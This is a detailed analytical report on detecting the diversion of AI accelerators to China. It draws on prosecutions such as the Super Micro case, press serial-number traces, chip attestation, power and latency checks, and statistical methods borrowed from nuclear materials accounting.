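In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert Super Micro servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they directed a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of these in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to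 China, while false documents named Company-1 as the user.

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers went to China, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did.

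Super Micro is not a defendant. It called the alleged conduct "a contravention of the Company's policies" and said it had a robust compliance programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). In August it added that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. However, the company had broken export-control rules before (Fortune, 2026).

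If the allegations are true, the number of accelerators Super Micro received could have exactly matched the number it shipped. The company built them into servers and shipped the servers to a customer that had ordered them. The customer could have confirmed every serial number, but its confirmation would have been unreliable because it was allegedly part of the scheme. Detecting the alleged diversion would have required a truthful record from wherever the servers ended up.

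Prosecutors give the servers' value in dollars, so the number of accelerators has to be estimated. In another smuggling case, a reseller allegedly ordered 27 servers with Nvidia H100s for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy 8,900 servers, with 71,000 accelerators if each server had eight. At about $415,000 each, the price of a B200 server in China in mid-2025, it would buy 6,000 servers with 48,000 accelerators. Both accelerator counts are within Baker's range for a serious violation.

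The speed of diversion matters as much as the total. Between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. That would be roughly 10,000 to 14,500 accelerators in about three weeks, so an inspector who reconciled the counts once a quarter might not have checked until they had all left.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1 bought more. They put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. Company-1 accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to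 The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Even in an honest company, compliance staff will come under pressure when they hold up that much revenue.

The audits allegedly failed because inspectors saw replicas instead of real servers. Prosecutors say the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels, used some for a company audit in August 2025, and prepared some of the same ones for a Commerce Department inspection that December. An inspector who only reads labels and counts boxes can't tell such replicas from working servers.

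This was a known weakness. Late in Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department reportedly asked Nvidia to find out how its chips were reaching China, and Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Quartz, citing The Information, says a person close to Super Micro described smugglers copying serial numbers onto other servers before inspections. Five anonymous smugglers claimed that Super Micro's checks hadn't caught them. They had reason to boast, but their account closely resembles what prosecutors later alleged. Nvidia, Super Micro and Dell responded that they follow the export rules or require their partners to.

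### Resellers and a second government

On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California reseller EarthMade Computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges, still unproven, that he had smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China. At $281,000 per server, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers with 8,500 accelerators, a little below the lower end of Baker's range. Nvidia responded that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions and would continue.

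Lui and others allegedly gave American manufacturers false documents about the final users, then sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. According to the indictment, as reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, though shipping companies don't normally need hundreds of AI servers.

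As in the Super Micro case, a sale to EarthMade would match EarthMade's receipt in chip accounts, so the accounts should list each server as open until a data centre reports receiving it. A reseller with a thousand open servers would draw scrutiny long before a prosecutor had to reconstruct its payments. A fake data centre could still report receiving the servers, so someone would have to visit at least a sample of the buildings.

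In September 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia B300 accelerators to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer elsewhere in Asia never passes through American customs, so an inspector needs Taiwanese records to follow it. American regulators can ask an American brand for its sales list, but they may need Taiwan's help to find out what a contract manufacturer there delivered.

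### Two serial-number searches in Shanghai

Journalists have traced some diverted machines with methods an inspector could use. Business Today summarises a Bloomberg News investigation of 22 Dell servers with Nvidia H800 accelerators, which the United States restricted for export to China in 2023. According to documents submitted to Chinese authorities, a company in Shanghai had the servers. Bloomberg checked the serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sales and found that they matched servers Dell had sold to Aperia Cloud Services in Singapore, then one of Nvidia's approved cloud partners.

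This finding comes from the press, not a court, and nobody has established how the servers got from Singapore to Shanghai. Aperia denies wrongdoing. Dell says it stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. In the same month, Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Nvidia said Aperia was no longer an active customer by then.

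If each server had eight accelerators, the total was 176, far too few to show up in any comparison of factory totals. The serial numbers linked the two ends of the route without any evidence about the middle, but Bloomberg needed Chinese documents and a cooperative source to get both sets of numbers.

Bloomberg could only partly trace a more valuable machine, a GB300 NVL72 rack that it found in November 2026 in documents for a loan from a Shanghai bank, which had accepted the rack as collateral. Nvidia's chief executive once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. Bloomberg entered the serial number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made the rack. Gigabyte declined to name the buyer or the date of sale, citing company policy, and said it complies with the law. Nvidia didn't respond. Another company at the same site had reported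 32 servers with H200 accelerators, also apparently made by Gigabyte, but listed no serial numbers, which left Bloomberg with even less information for tracing them.

### A register that links the parts

With a linked register, inspectors could do this kind of search routinely. Each accelerator's entry would list the board it is mounted on, each board's entry its server, and each server's entry its current holder and its rack, if any. An inspector could start from the number of any accelerator, board, server or rack and find the others linked to it. An assembler that moved an accelerator to a new board would change one link instead of registering a new machine.

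Registering boards and servers as well as accelerators would add a modest amount of work. The 416,640 accelerators in the hypothetical quarter would fill 52,080 servers. With one board in each server, the register would need 520,800 entries, 25% more than a list of accelerators alone. Gigabyte could have withheld its customer's name from reporters and still given it to an inspector.

The links also expose some tricks that a list of servers would not reveal. For example, if a company removes a board but keeps the case, the server's label remains even though the eight accelerators listed under it are gone. Duplicate serial numbers are harder to spot, because the owner of a smuggled server is unlikely to report it.

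A register also contains only what its users enter. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, a register would have listed Company-1 as the holder of thousands of servers that were in China. Smugglers won't volunteer serial numbers at the border either. The Straits Times describes an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025 under the description "storage chassis". The customs code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 per unit was too high for a chassis but typical of a server with Nvidia's Hopper accelerators. If the goods were servers, the shipment contained about 40 of them.

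### Identity checks answered by the chip

Anyone can copy a label, so an inspector would do better to get the identity from the chip itself. The chipmaker stores a secret number, called a private key, inside each accelerator and enters a matching public key in the register. The inspector sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator uses its private key to calculate a signature for that number, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A recorded signature from an earlier check won't work because the random number is different every time. Nvidia has built such keys into its data-centre accelerators since the H100 so that customers can confirm a chip is genuine.

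An empty case with a perfect label can't produce a signature. The inspector would need to unpack servers and power them on, which takes time, but testing a few would be enough to expose a warehouse of replicas. If half the boxes held replicas, a random sample of five would have a 97% chance of including at least one. If only one box in a hundred held a replica, the inspector would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance. The inspector has to choose the boxes, because a "friendly" auditor could test only the real ones.

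Some servers with real accelerators will also fail to start. The inspector can open these and look for the accelerators, then ask for a second test after repair. A cheater might also connect a replica to the real accelerator in another country and relay the random number to it. Disconnecting the server from every network before the test prevents this.

The signature is only as reliable as the company that issues the keys. A smuggler or corrupt reseller has no way to make a second accelerator with the same key, but a chipmaker could, and under a treaty, inspectors would have to consider that a government might order one to. Even without duplicates, undeclared accelerators would go unnoticed if nobody tested them.

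### Comparing purchases with power

Accelerators use so much electricity that a buyer's power supply limits how many it can run. If a server with eight H100s draws 10 kW, and cooling and other equipment add 30%, each server needs 13 kW. Had Company-1 really installed 8,900 such servers, it would have needed about 115 MW, as much as a large data centre. A regulator could have raised the alarm by asking where the power connection was, without inspecting any servers.

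The power company and the building's owner would be better sources for this answer than the buyer, as long as they aren't involved in the diversion. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had false leases ready for this question. A buyer could also claim that its servers are in storage until a data centre opens. This is sometimes true, but few honest companies would leave thousands of servers worth $281,000 each in boxes for months.

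The comparison works best when the fraud is large and the building is obviously inadequate. A company with 4,000 servers would need 52 MW. If it diverted 200 of them, its demand would fall by only 2.6 MW, and normal changes in the remaining servers' workload could easily hide that. Diverting 22 servers would reduce demand by less than 0.3 MW. A buyer with an older data centre could also point to power its old machines were already using.

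Inspectors can also work backward from power figures to judge what a suspicious building contains. Bloomberg reviewed construction plans for the Shanghai site where it had found the GB300 rack. The plans called for so much computing per unit of electricity that chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei would have had great difficulty meeting them. This doesn't prove that the operators obtained enough Nvidia accelerators, since a plan can be unrealistic. Local media described a site for as many as 800,000 servers, and the smuggled equipment in the loan documents was a small fraction of that.

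### Location checks

Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that a bill in the US Congress would require advanced chips to include location-tracking technology, though industry leaders doubt that this would end smuggling. In one tracking method, a trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × t km away.

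Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there couldn't answer a computer in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds, or 38 over optical fibre. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away but never closer, so a smuggler gains nothing by adding delays, but an honest owner with a bad connection might need another test. The method is also less useful over short distances. Taipei is roughly 700 km from Shanghai, so an answer in six milliseconds, which allows for up to 900 km, wouldn't establish which of the two cities the chip was in.

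The bigger weakness is that an unpowered chip can't respond. Accelerators spend weeks in ships, customs sheds and warehouses, where smugglers are most likely to redirect them. A chip that doesn't respond may be in transit, in storage, broken, behind a data centre's security barriers, or in China. If the rules allowed 90 days from shipment to the first response, everything that left Super Micro in the busy weeks of April and May 2025 could have reached China well before the deadline.

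The accounts can at least discourage buyers from leaving checks unanswered. Each accelerator could stay on the open list until its first valid response, and the register could block further sales to a buyer with too many overdue accelerators. If a buyer wanted to store servers for longer, an inspector could test a sample, seal the pallets and return later to check the seals, as nuclear inspectors do with drums. Repeated checks after installation would also reveal when a working accelerator had disappeared, though not where it had gone.

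None of these checks can detect a diversion in which the chip doesn't move. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Quartz, that Chinese engineers were using brokers to access Nvidia servers outside China. If the declared owner rents those servers to an undeclared user, the serial numbers, signatures, power demand and location can all be correct. Inspectors would need the data centre's customer records to find out who was using the chips.

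## Deciding how large a gap should raise an alarm

Every balance that relies on an estimated yield leaves some gap, even when no chips have been diverted, so inspectors must decide in advance how large a gap they will accept without an investigation. This limit depends on how many missing accelerators would matter (the target quantity) and how large a gap honest error usually produces.

### How many missing accelerators would matter

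The target for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb. Accelerators have no equivalent quantity, because nobody knows how many it takes to train a dangerous AI system. The target could instead be based on how many someone could run without anyone noticing the building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 m². One with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

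A target of 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 H100s) would make the accounts useful for detecting diversions that satellites might miss. If a state diverted 50,000 accelerators and spread them over ten or twenty small buildings, satellites might not detect them, but the accounts would be 50,000 short.

The 10 MW figure is rough. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. The largest it missed was 3.2 MW, so the limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. They also assume that nobody is hiding the building. They don't think inspectors could rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

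One reason for a smaller target is that, according to Scher and Thiergart, a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, which needs about 6 MW, and could train one model across several such clusters. Baker's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips assumes that the violator uses them for a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips for multiple months. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a covert training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically feasible, but so hard to maintain that it would make sense only for someone who cared more about secrecy than cost.

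Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in proposed agreements, including those in *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Some are limits on computing speed, which are easy to convert into a number of chips because an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision.

| Limit | As stated | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, largest unmonitored cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |
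| Miotti and colleagues, licence required | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 100 |
| Aguirre, licence required | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 1,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibited | 10¹⁹ operations per second | 10,000 |
| Aguirre, prohibited | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 |

Other limits apply to the total number of operations in a training run, so the number of chips a violator needs depends on how long they are willing to wait. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, and they calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit, at 8-bit precision and half the chips' maximum speed. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach it in 28 hours, the 10²⁵ limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues in 12 days, and the 10²⁷ limit proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues in a little over three years.

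A target of 10,000 therefore suits a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ fairly well. It is far too large for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴, which 32 missing H100s could exceed in a year. Only tracking serial numbers could detect a loss that small.

The target would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year. If that continued, about 1,100 H100s could do in two years' time what 10,000 can do today.

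Faster chips also reduce the number that must be diverted to reach a given amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts the roughly 80,000 accelerators in the Super Micro case, about half of them B200s, as 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the other half were about as fast as H100s, each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents are only about 4,000 B200s. A treaty should therefore state its target in computing power, and inspectors should convert it into a number of accelerators for each product.

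### The standard error of a gap

Inspectors describe the usual size of an honest gap by its standard error. If honest gaps follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds of them are within one standard error of zero and 95% are within two.

Shoman (2024) notes in the *MAPIT User's Guide*, a manual for accounting software from Sandia National Laboratories, that counting is the only kind of measurement that can be completely accurate. If a packaging plant counts its HBM stacks properly, that count adds nothing to the standard error. The error comes from numbers the inspector has to estimate, such as the share of dies that should have worked.

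Independent errors partly cancel, because one may be too high when another is too low. To combine them, the inspector squares each standard error, adds the squares and takes the square root:

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If die yield contributes an error of 11,900 accelerators and packaging loss contributes 2,170, the combined error is about 12,100 rather than their sum of 14,070. Knowing the packaging loss exactly would reduce the combined error by less than 2%, so an inspector would gain more by improving the yield estimate.

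The formula above doesn't apply to errors with a common cause, because they are not independent. Suppose an inspector uses the same packaging allowance for four products, each with an error of 2,170. If the allowance is too low for one product, it is probably too low for all of them, and the four errors add up to 8,680, whereas four independent errors would combine to 4,340.

A common cause can also make errors cancel. Sandia National Laboratories' formula subtracts a term for this, because an instrument that reads too high does so for both the opening and the closing stock. The same would happen with untested wafers. Suppose a foundry has 5,000 untested wafers at the start of a quarter and 6,000 at the end, with 62 dies on each, and overestimates the yield by two percentage points both times. It overstates its opening stock by 6,200 good dies and its closing stock by 7,440, but the balance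 uses only the difference between the two stocks, so the error is 1,240 dies.

### False alarms and missed diversions

Inspectors investigate when a gap exceeds the alarm threshold. With a higher threshold, they investigate fewer honest factories but miss more diversions. Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a training manual from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. Only a smaller standard error reduces both.

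In the manual's example, the limits on either side of zero should contain 95% of the gaps caused by ordinary error. An inspector looking for missing chips mainly cares about gaps above zero, so the whole 5% chance of a false alarm can go on that side. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the threshold is then 1.645 standard errors above zero. A large gap below zero, which means a surplus of chips, still needs an explanation, since the factory could have recorded a shipment twice or made chips from parts it never declared.

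A diversion exactly as large as the threshold would raise the alarm only half the time, because honest error is as likely to reduce the gap as to increase it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the diversion has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger. The total is 3.29, the factor in the nuclear formula. For a diversion of D accelerators and a threshold of k standard errors,

detection probability = Φ(D/σ − k)

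where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard errors above its centre. With D = 3.29σ and k = 1.645, this gives Φ(1.645), or 95%.

A false-alarm rate of 5% may be too high. Inspectors who closed 100 balances a year would investigate about five in which no chips had been diverted. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* (Burr, Bonner and colleagues) gives the usual nuclear threshold as two to three standard errors. At three standard errors, the inspectors would have a false alarm about once in seven years, but they would have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if it were at least 4.645 standard errors.

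The bell curve is easier to justify for plutonium than for chips. As Burr and colleagues explain, a nuclear balance combines many separate measurements, and the sum of many small errors tends towards a bell curve. For chips, most of the error comes from a single source, the inspector's uncertainty about the true die yield. The error in a guess about one number may not follow a bell curve, so the percentages below are useful for planning but shouldn't be taken as precise.

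### Tolerances for the hypothetical quarter

In the hypothetical quarter, a foundry finished 20,000 wafers with 1,240,000 dies, of which 70% were usable, and the packaging plant made 416,640 accelerators. Suppose the inspector's own estimate of the die yield has a standard error of two percentage points. That error equals 24,800 dies, which is enough for 12,400 packages, or about 11,900 accelerators after the 4% packaging loss. The alarm threshold is then a gap of 19,600 accelerators, and the inspector can reliably detect (with a 95% chance) diversions of about 39,000 or more.

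Two points may even be optimistic, since the defect densities that TSMC once published for a single process imply yields that span about three points for an 800 mm² die. The foundry's own test results are much more precise, but a foundry stealing dies would have falsified them.

Counting HBM stacks gives a far smaller error. The memory makers report shipping 3,472,000 stacks, enough for 434,000 packages at eight stacks each. If that count is exact, only the share of packages that fail has to be estimated. If that share has a standard error of half a percentage point, the gap has a standard error of 2,170 accelerators. The alarm threshold is then about 3,570 accelerators, and reliable detection starts at about 7,100.

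| Accelerators diverted | Chance of an alarm, die-yield balance | Chance of an alarm, HBM balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 58% |
| 7,100 | 15% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 21% | over 99% |
| 20,000 | 51% | over 99% |
| 39,000 | 95% | over 99% |

The die-yield balance is nearly useless against a diversion of 4,000 accelerators, because an honest foundry would set off the alarm half as often as a dishonest one. The HBM balance would detect a diversion of 10,000 accelerators almost every time. But if the target is 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4,000 Blackwell processors, it would miss four diversions in ten. To detect a diversion of 4,000 reliably, the inspector would have to know the packaging loss to within 0.28 percentage points, or the die yield to within 0.2.

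These figures for HBM depend on several assumptions:

- All the memory makers report every stack they ship, and the plant has no stacks left over from before the accounts opened.
- Someone has counted the unused stacks and unfinished packages on the cut-off date.
- The inspector knows how many stacks each package contains, including any that are switched off.
- The estimate of packaging loss doesn't come only from the plant that might be cheating.

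The most important assumption in the HBM calculation is that memory makers report all their shipments. If a memory maker left 1% of its shipments out of its reports, the plant could use those 34,720 stacks to make 4,340 packages, and the HBM balance would still close. Only the die balance could reveal the extra packages, and it can't reliably detect fewer than 39,000.

A fixed percentage would be simpler than a calculated threshold. The American rule for some HBM exports uses one, treating a discrepancy of 1% as a red flag. In the example, 1% of the stacks would be enough for 4,340 packages, which happens to be close to the target of 4,000, but at a plant ten times as large it would be enough for 43,400. A fixed percentage lets more accelerators go missing from larger plants without raising an alarm, although a hidden data centre of a given size is just as dangerous whichever plant its chips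 came from.

Much of the statistical tolerance is needed only because plants are allowed to discard their failed packages. If a plant keeps them, inspectors can count the failures instead of estimating them, and can therefore detect much smaller diversions. If at least 1% of the quarter's 17,360 failures, or 174 packages, were good, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Some genuine failures will pass a retest, so the real limit would be higher than 174, but it should still be far below 7,100.

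### Small diversions over eight quarters

Someone who diverts chips slowly can stay below any quarterly threshold. Suppose the packaging plant diverts 2,000 accelerators every quarter for two years, or 16,000 in all. The HBM balance has only a 23% chance of raising an alarm in each quarter. Pillay's manual recommends combining data from several periods to detect gradual losses like this.

How much that helps depends on the kind of error. Random error changes from quarter to quarter, so it partly cancels and grows only with the square root of the number of quarters. Over eight quarters it becomes 2.8 times as large. Constant bias has the same size and direction every time, so after eight quarters it is eight times as large. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, stress that inspectors have to estimate the two separately for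 this reason. If r is the random error in one quarter and b is the bias, the error after n quarters is

√(n × r² + n² × b²)

The table applies this to the HBM balance. All three rows start with the same error of about 2,170 accelerators in one quarter.

| Kind of error | Error after eight quarters | Total diversion detected with 95% probability | Per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 6,140 | 20,200 | 2,500 |
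| Mostly random (r = 2,000, b = 840) | 8,800 | 28,900 | 3,600 |
| All constant | 17,360 | 57,100 | 7,100 |

If the error is all random, adding up eight quarters lets the inspector detect a quarterly theft about a third as large as the smallest one detectable from a single quarter, but if the error is all constant, it doesn't help at all. In the middle row, constant error makes up 15% of the squared error in one quarter and almost 60% after eight.

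Most of the error in chip accounts is probably bias. Luck alone would change the number of failed packages by only about 130 a quarter. The rest of the 2,170 comes from not knowing the plant's true failure rate, and an inspector who assumes 4% when the rate is really 4.5% will make the same mistake next quarter. The bias will shift somewhat as a product matures and its losses change, but it won't average out the way luck does.

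Inspectors could measure the failure rate again after four quarters, for instance by watching some lots go through final test. If the new estimate were independent of the first, the errors in the two would partly cancel, and the smallest total diversion inspectors could reliably detect over eight quarters would fall from 57,100 to about 40,400. Another year of data with the same estimate would not help them determine its bias.

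### Cumulative and sequential tests

The simplest test for slow diversion is to add up all the gaps and compare the total with a threshold that reflects the error over the whole period. Mistakes in the stock counts between the first and last cancel out in the total. If the plant overcounts its closing stock by 1,000 packages, that quarter's gap is 1,000 too small, but the next quarter's is 1,000 too large.

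If a thief takes 2,000 accelerators a quarter and all the error is random, the cumulative test has an 83% chance of raising an alarm after two years. With thresholds set to give an honest plant the same 5% chance of a false alarm over the two years, testing each quarter separately has only a 38% chance of detecting the theft. Avenhaus and Jaech described this effect for nuclear plants. According to Sandia, Burr and Hamada later found that closing balances more often also doesn't improve detection of slow losses when there is bias.

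But a two-year total comes so late that a buyer could have used the first stolen accelerators for most of that time. The total can also hide a theft that starts halfway through, because harmless shortfalls and surpluses from earlier quarters remain in it.

Sequential tests update a score after every quarter and raise an alarm as soon as it gets too high. The software that Shoman describes includes one called Page's test. In a simple version, the inspector adds each new gap to the score and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, the score resets to zero, so earlier surpluses can't offset a later theft.

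In the invented example below, a plant diverts 3,000 accelerators per quarter, starting in the fifth quarter. With an allowance of 1,000 and an alarm level of 7,500, the chance of a false alarm over eight quarters is roughly 5% if the errors are random.

| Quarter | Gap | Cumulative gap | Sequential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,500 | −1,500 | 0 |
| 2 | 800 | −700 | 0 |
| 3 | −2,000 | −2,700 | 0 |
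| 4 | −300 | −3,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 3,400 | 400 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,300 | 3,300 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| 8 | 3,300 | 9,100 | 8,100 |

No single gap reaches the quarterly threshold of 3,570. The cumulative gap of 9,100 is also below its threshold, which is about 10,100 after eight quarters. The sequential score passes 7,500 in the eighth quarter because it excludes the surpluses from before the theft began. If the theft had started in the first quarter, the cumulative test would have been better.

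Inspectors don't know when a theft will start, so they would want to run both tests along with the quarterly one. Each added test increases the chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to be somewhat higher.

A test that uses only the gaps cannot distinguish diversion from a bad estimate. If the inspector's allowance for packaging losses is too low by 1,500 packages a quarter, an honest plant's sequential score will rise by about 500 a quarter and eventually set off the alarm. The alarm would at least be a reason to measure the losses again.

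### Where one missing chip is enough

From final test onwards, inspectors compare lists of serial numbers, so they don't need a standard error. Even one number out of 416,640 missing from the server assembler's records is a discrepancy.

Staff still make bookkeeping errors, such as scanning a label twice, swapping two digits or recording a delivery a day late. If one entry in 10,000 were wrong, the example quarter would produce about 42 mismatches even if nothing were stolen. Most would be easy to resolve, because a typing error usually leaves a missing serial number and a very similar unknown one, while a stolen accelerator leaves only a missing number.

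Ignoring small discrepancies would be the wrong way to deal with such errors. A tolerance of 0.1% would let a thief take 416 accelerators every quarter, or about 3,300 in two years. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those would make up most of the target quantity. The inspector can allow time to correct the records, but every missing number should stay open until someone finds the accelerator or explains what happened to it.

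Most known diversion happens at these later stages. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 280,000 chips to China in 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 110,000 to 751,000. The evidence behind the estimate mostly concerns chips that had already left the factory, and yield can't explain losses after that point.

Epoch AI's data includes a large unexplained gap between two counts of one company's processors. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is larger than any of the quarterly tolerances above. But the missing processors could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them were diverted. With a list of serial numbers,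 inspectors could have identified which processors to ask about.

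## What reconciliation from public data has shown

The tolerances calculated for the hypothetical quarter assume that inspectors can see each company's records. Outsiders have only earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's component dataset, which covers every quarter of 2024 and 2025, is the closest thing to a trial of cross-checking with these sources. It contains traces of one very large movement of memory to China, but no trace of an equally large movement of logic dies.

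### Subtracting known use from estimated supply

For each quarter, Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers made on 3 to 5 nm processes, of CoWoS packaging, and of HBM. It then subtracts what four American designers used and puts the rest in a row labelled "Other":

residual = estimated supply − estimated use by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon

Epoch AI's estimate for logic wafers starts from TSMC's revenue. In the fourth quarter of 2024, TSMC earned $6.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At an assumed $20,000 each, that is about 300,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity, which makes the world total about 334,000. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' figures for the end of each year and draws a straight line between them.

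The estimate of the HBM market's size comes from dividing one memory maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share, so a small error in the share changes the result a good deal. If analysts put the share at 50% when it is really 55%, a $6.8 billion market will look like a $7.5 billion one.

To estimate the wafers and memory the four designers used, Epoch AI starts from each chip's sales and allows for the weeks between manufacture and sale. It adds chips and parts in inventory, then converts the total using factors like those in the hypothetical quarter.

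This calculation includes no stock counts, so its residual is a much looser measure than the gap in a stage's balance. It combines other designers' purchases, idle packaging capacity, parts stored by suppliers and partners, and error. For example, Epoch AI doesn't track Huawei, Meta or Microsoft, so everything they use is included in "Other", even if they bought it openly.

Epoch AI's figures for individual companies agree well with those of other analysts. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The residual, the amount not attributed to any named company, is less certain because it is a small difference between large numbers. Epoch AI divides 2025's HBM among Nvidia (69%), Google (8%), AMD (7%) and Amazon (6%), which leaves 10%. The research firm TrendForce estimates 68%, 9%, 10% and 8% for the same companies, which leaves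 5%. The two sets of estimates differ by at most three percentage points for any company, but in a $35 billion market the residuals are $3.5 billion and $1.75 billion.

Some of the comparisons aren't fully independent. Epoch AI takes its packaging capacity figures partly from an industry website, then checks its estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of that capacity against the same website's estimates.

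### The memory that Chinese companies bought in late 2024

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on selling HBM to China, and companies had until 31 December to comply fully. Chinese buyers had more time than that to prepare, because the plan had leaked to the press in August, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts Samsung's total sales to China at 11.4 million stacks, which implies that more than 60% shipped in that month.

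Epoch AI finds an HBM residual of $2.65 billion, about 36% of supply, for the fourth quarter of 2024, and about $940 million, or 15%, for the next quarter. It argues that the first figure would be surprisingly large if it were only noise in the model, and that it fits reports of stockpiling.

Epoch AI estimates the value of the seven million stacks to compare them with the residual. It assumes a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte and a capacity of 16 GB per stack, because Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator has 64 GB in four stacks. On these assumptions, the shipment was worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, between half and two-thirds of the residual. With 24 GB stacks, it would have been worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, nearly the whole residual.

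The fourth quarter was less unusual than it seems, however. According to the same dataset, the four designers used 64% to 68% of the world's HBM throughout 2024, so the residual was at least 32% all year. It was worth about a billion dollars more in the fourth quarter because the market grew from $4.9 billion to $7.5 billion while the percentage stayed similar. An analyst who watched only the percentages would have noticed nothing odd until the drop in the following quarter.

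Timing could explain some of that drop. Epoch AI bases its supply figures on the memory makers' sales but counts most HBM as used only when a package enters the line. In the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used about $5.6 billion of HBM. If they had taken delivery of two weeks' worth, about $860 million, before New Year, counting it as used in the fourth quarter of 2024 would eliminate the drop, leaving a residual of $1.8 billion in both quarters.

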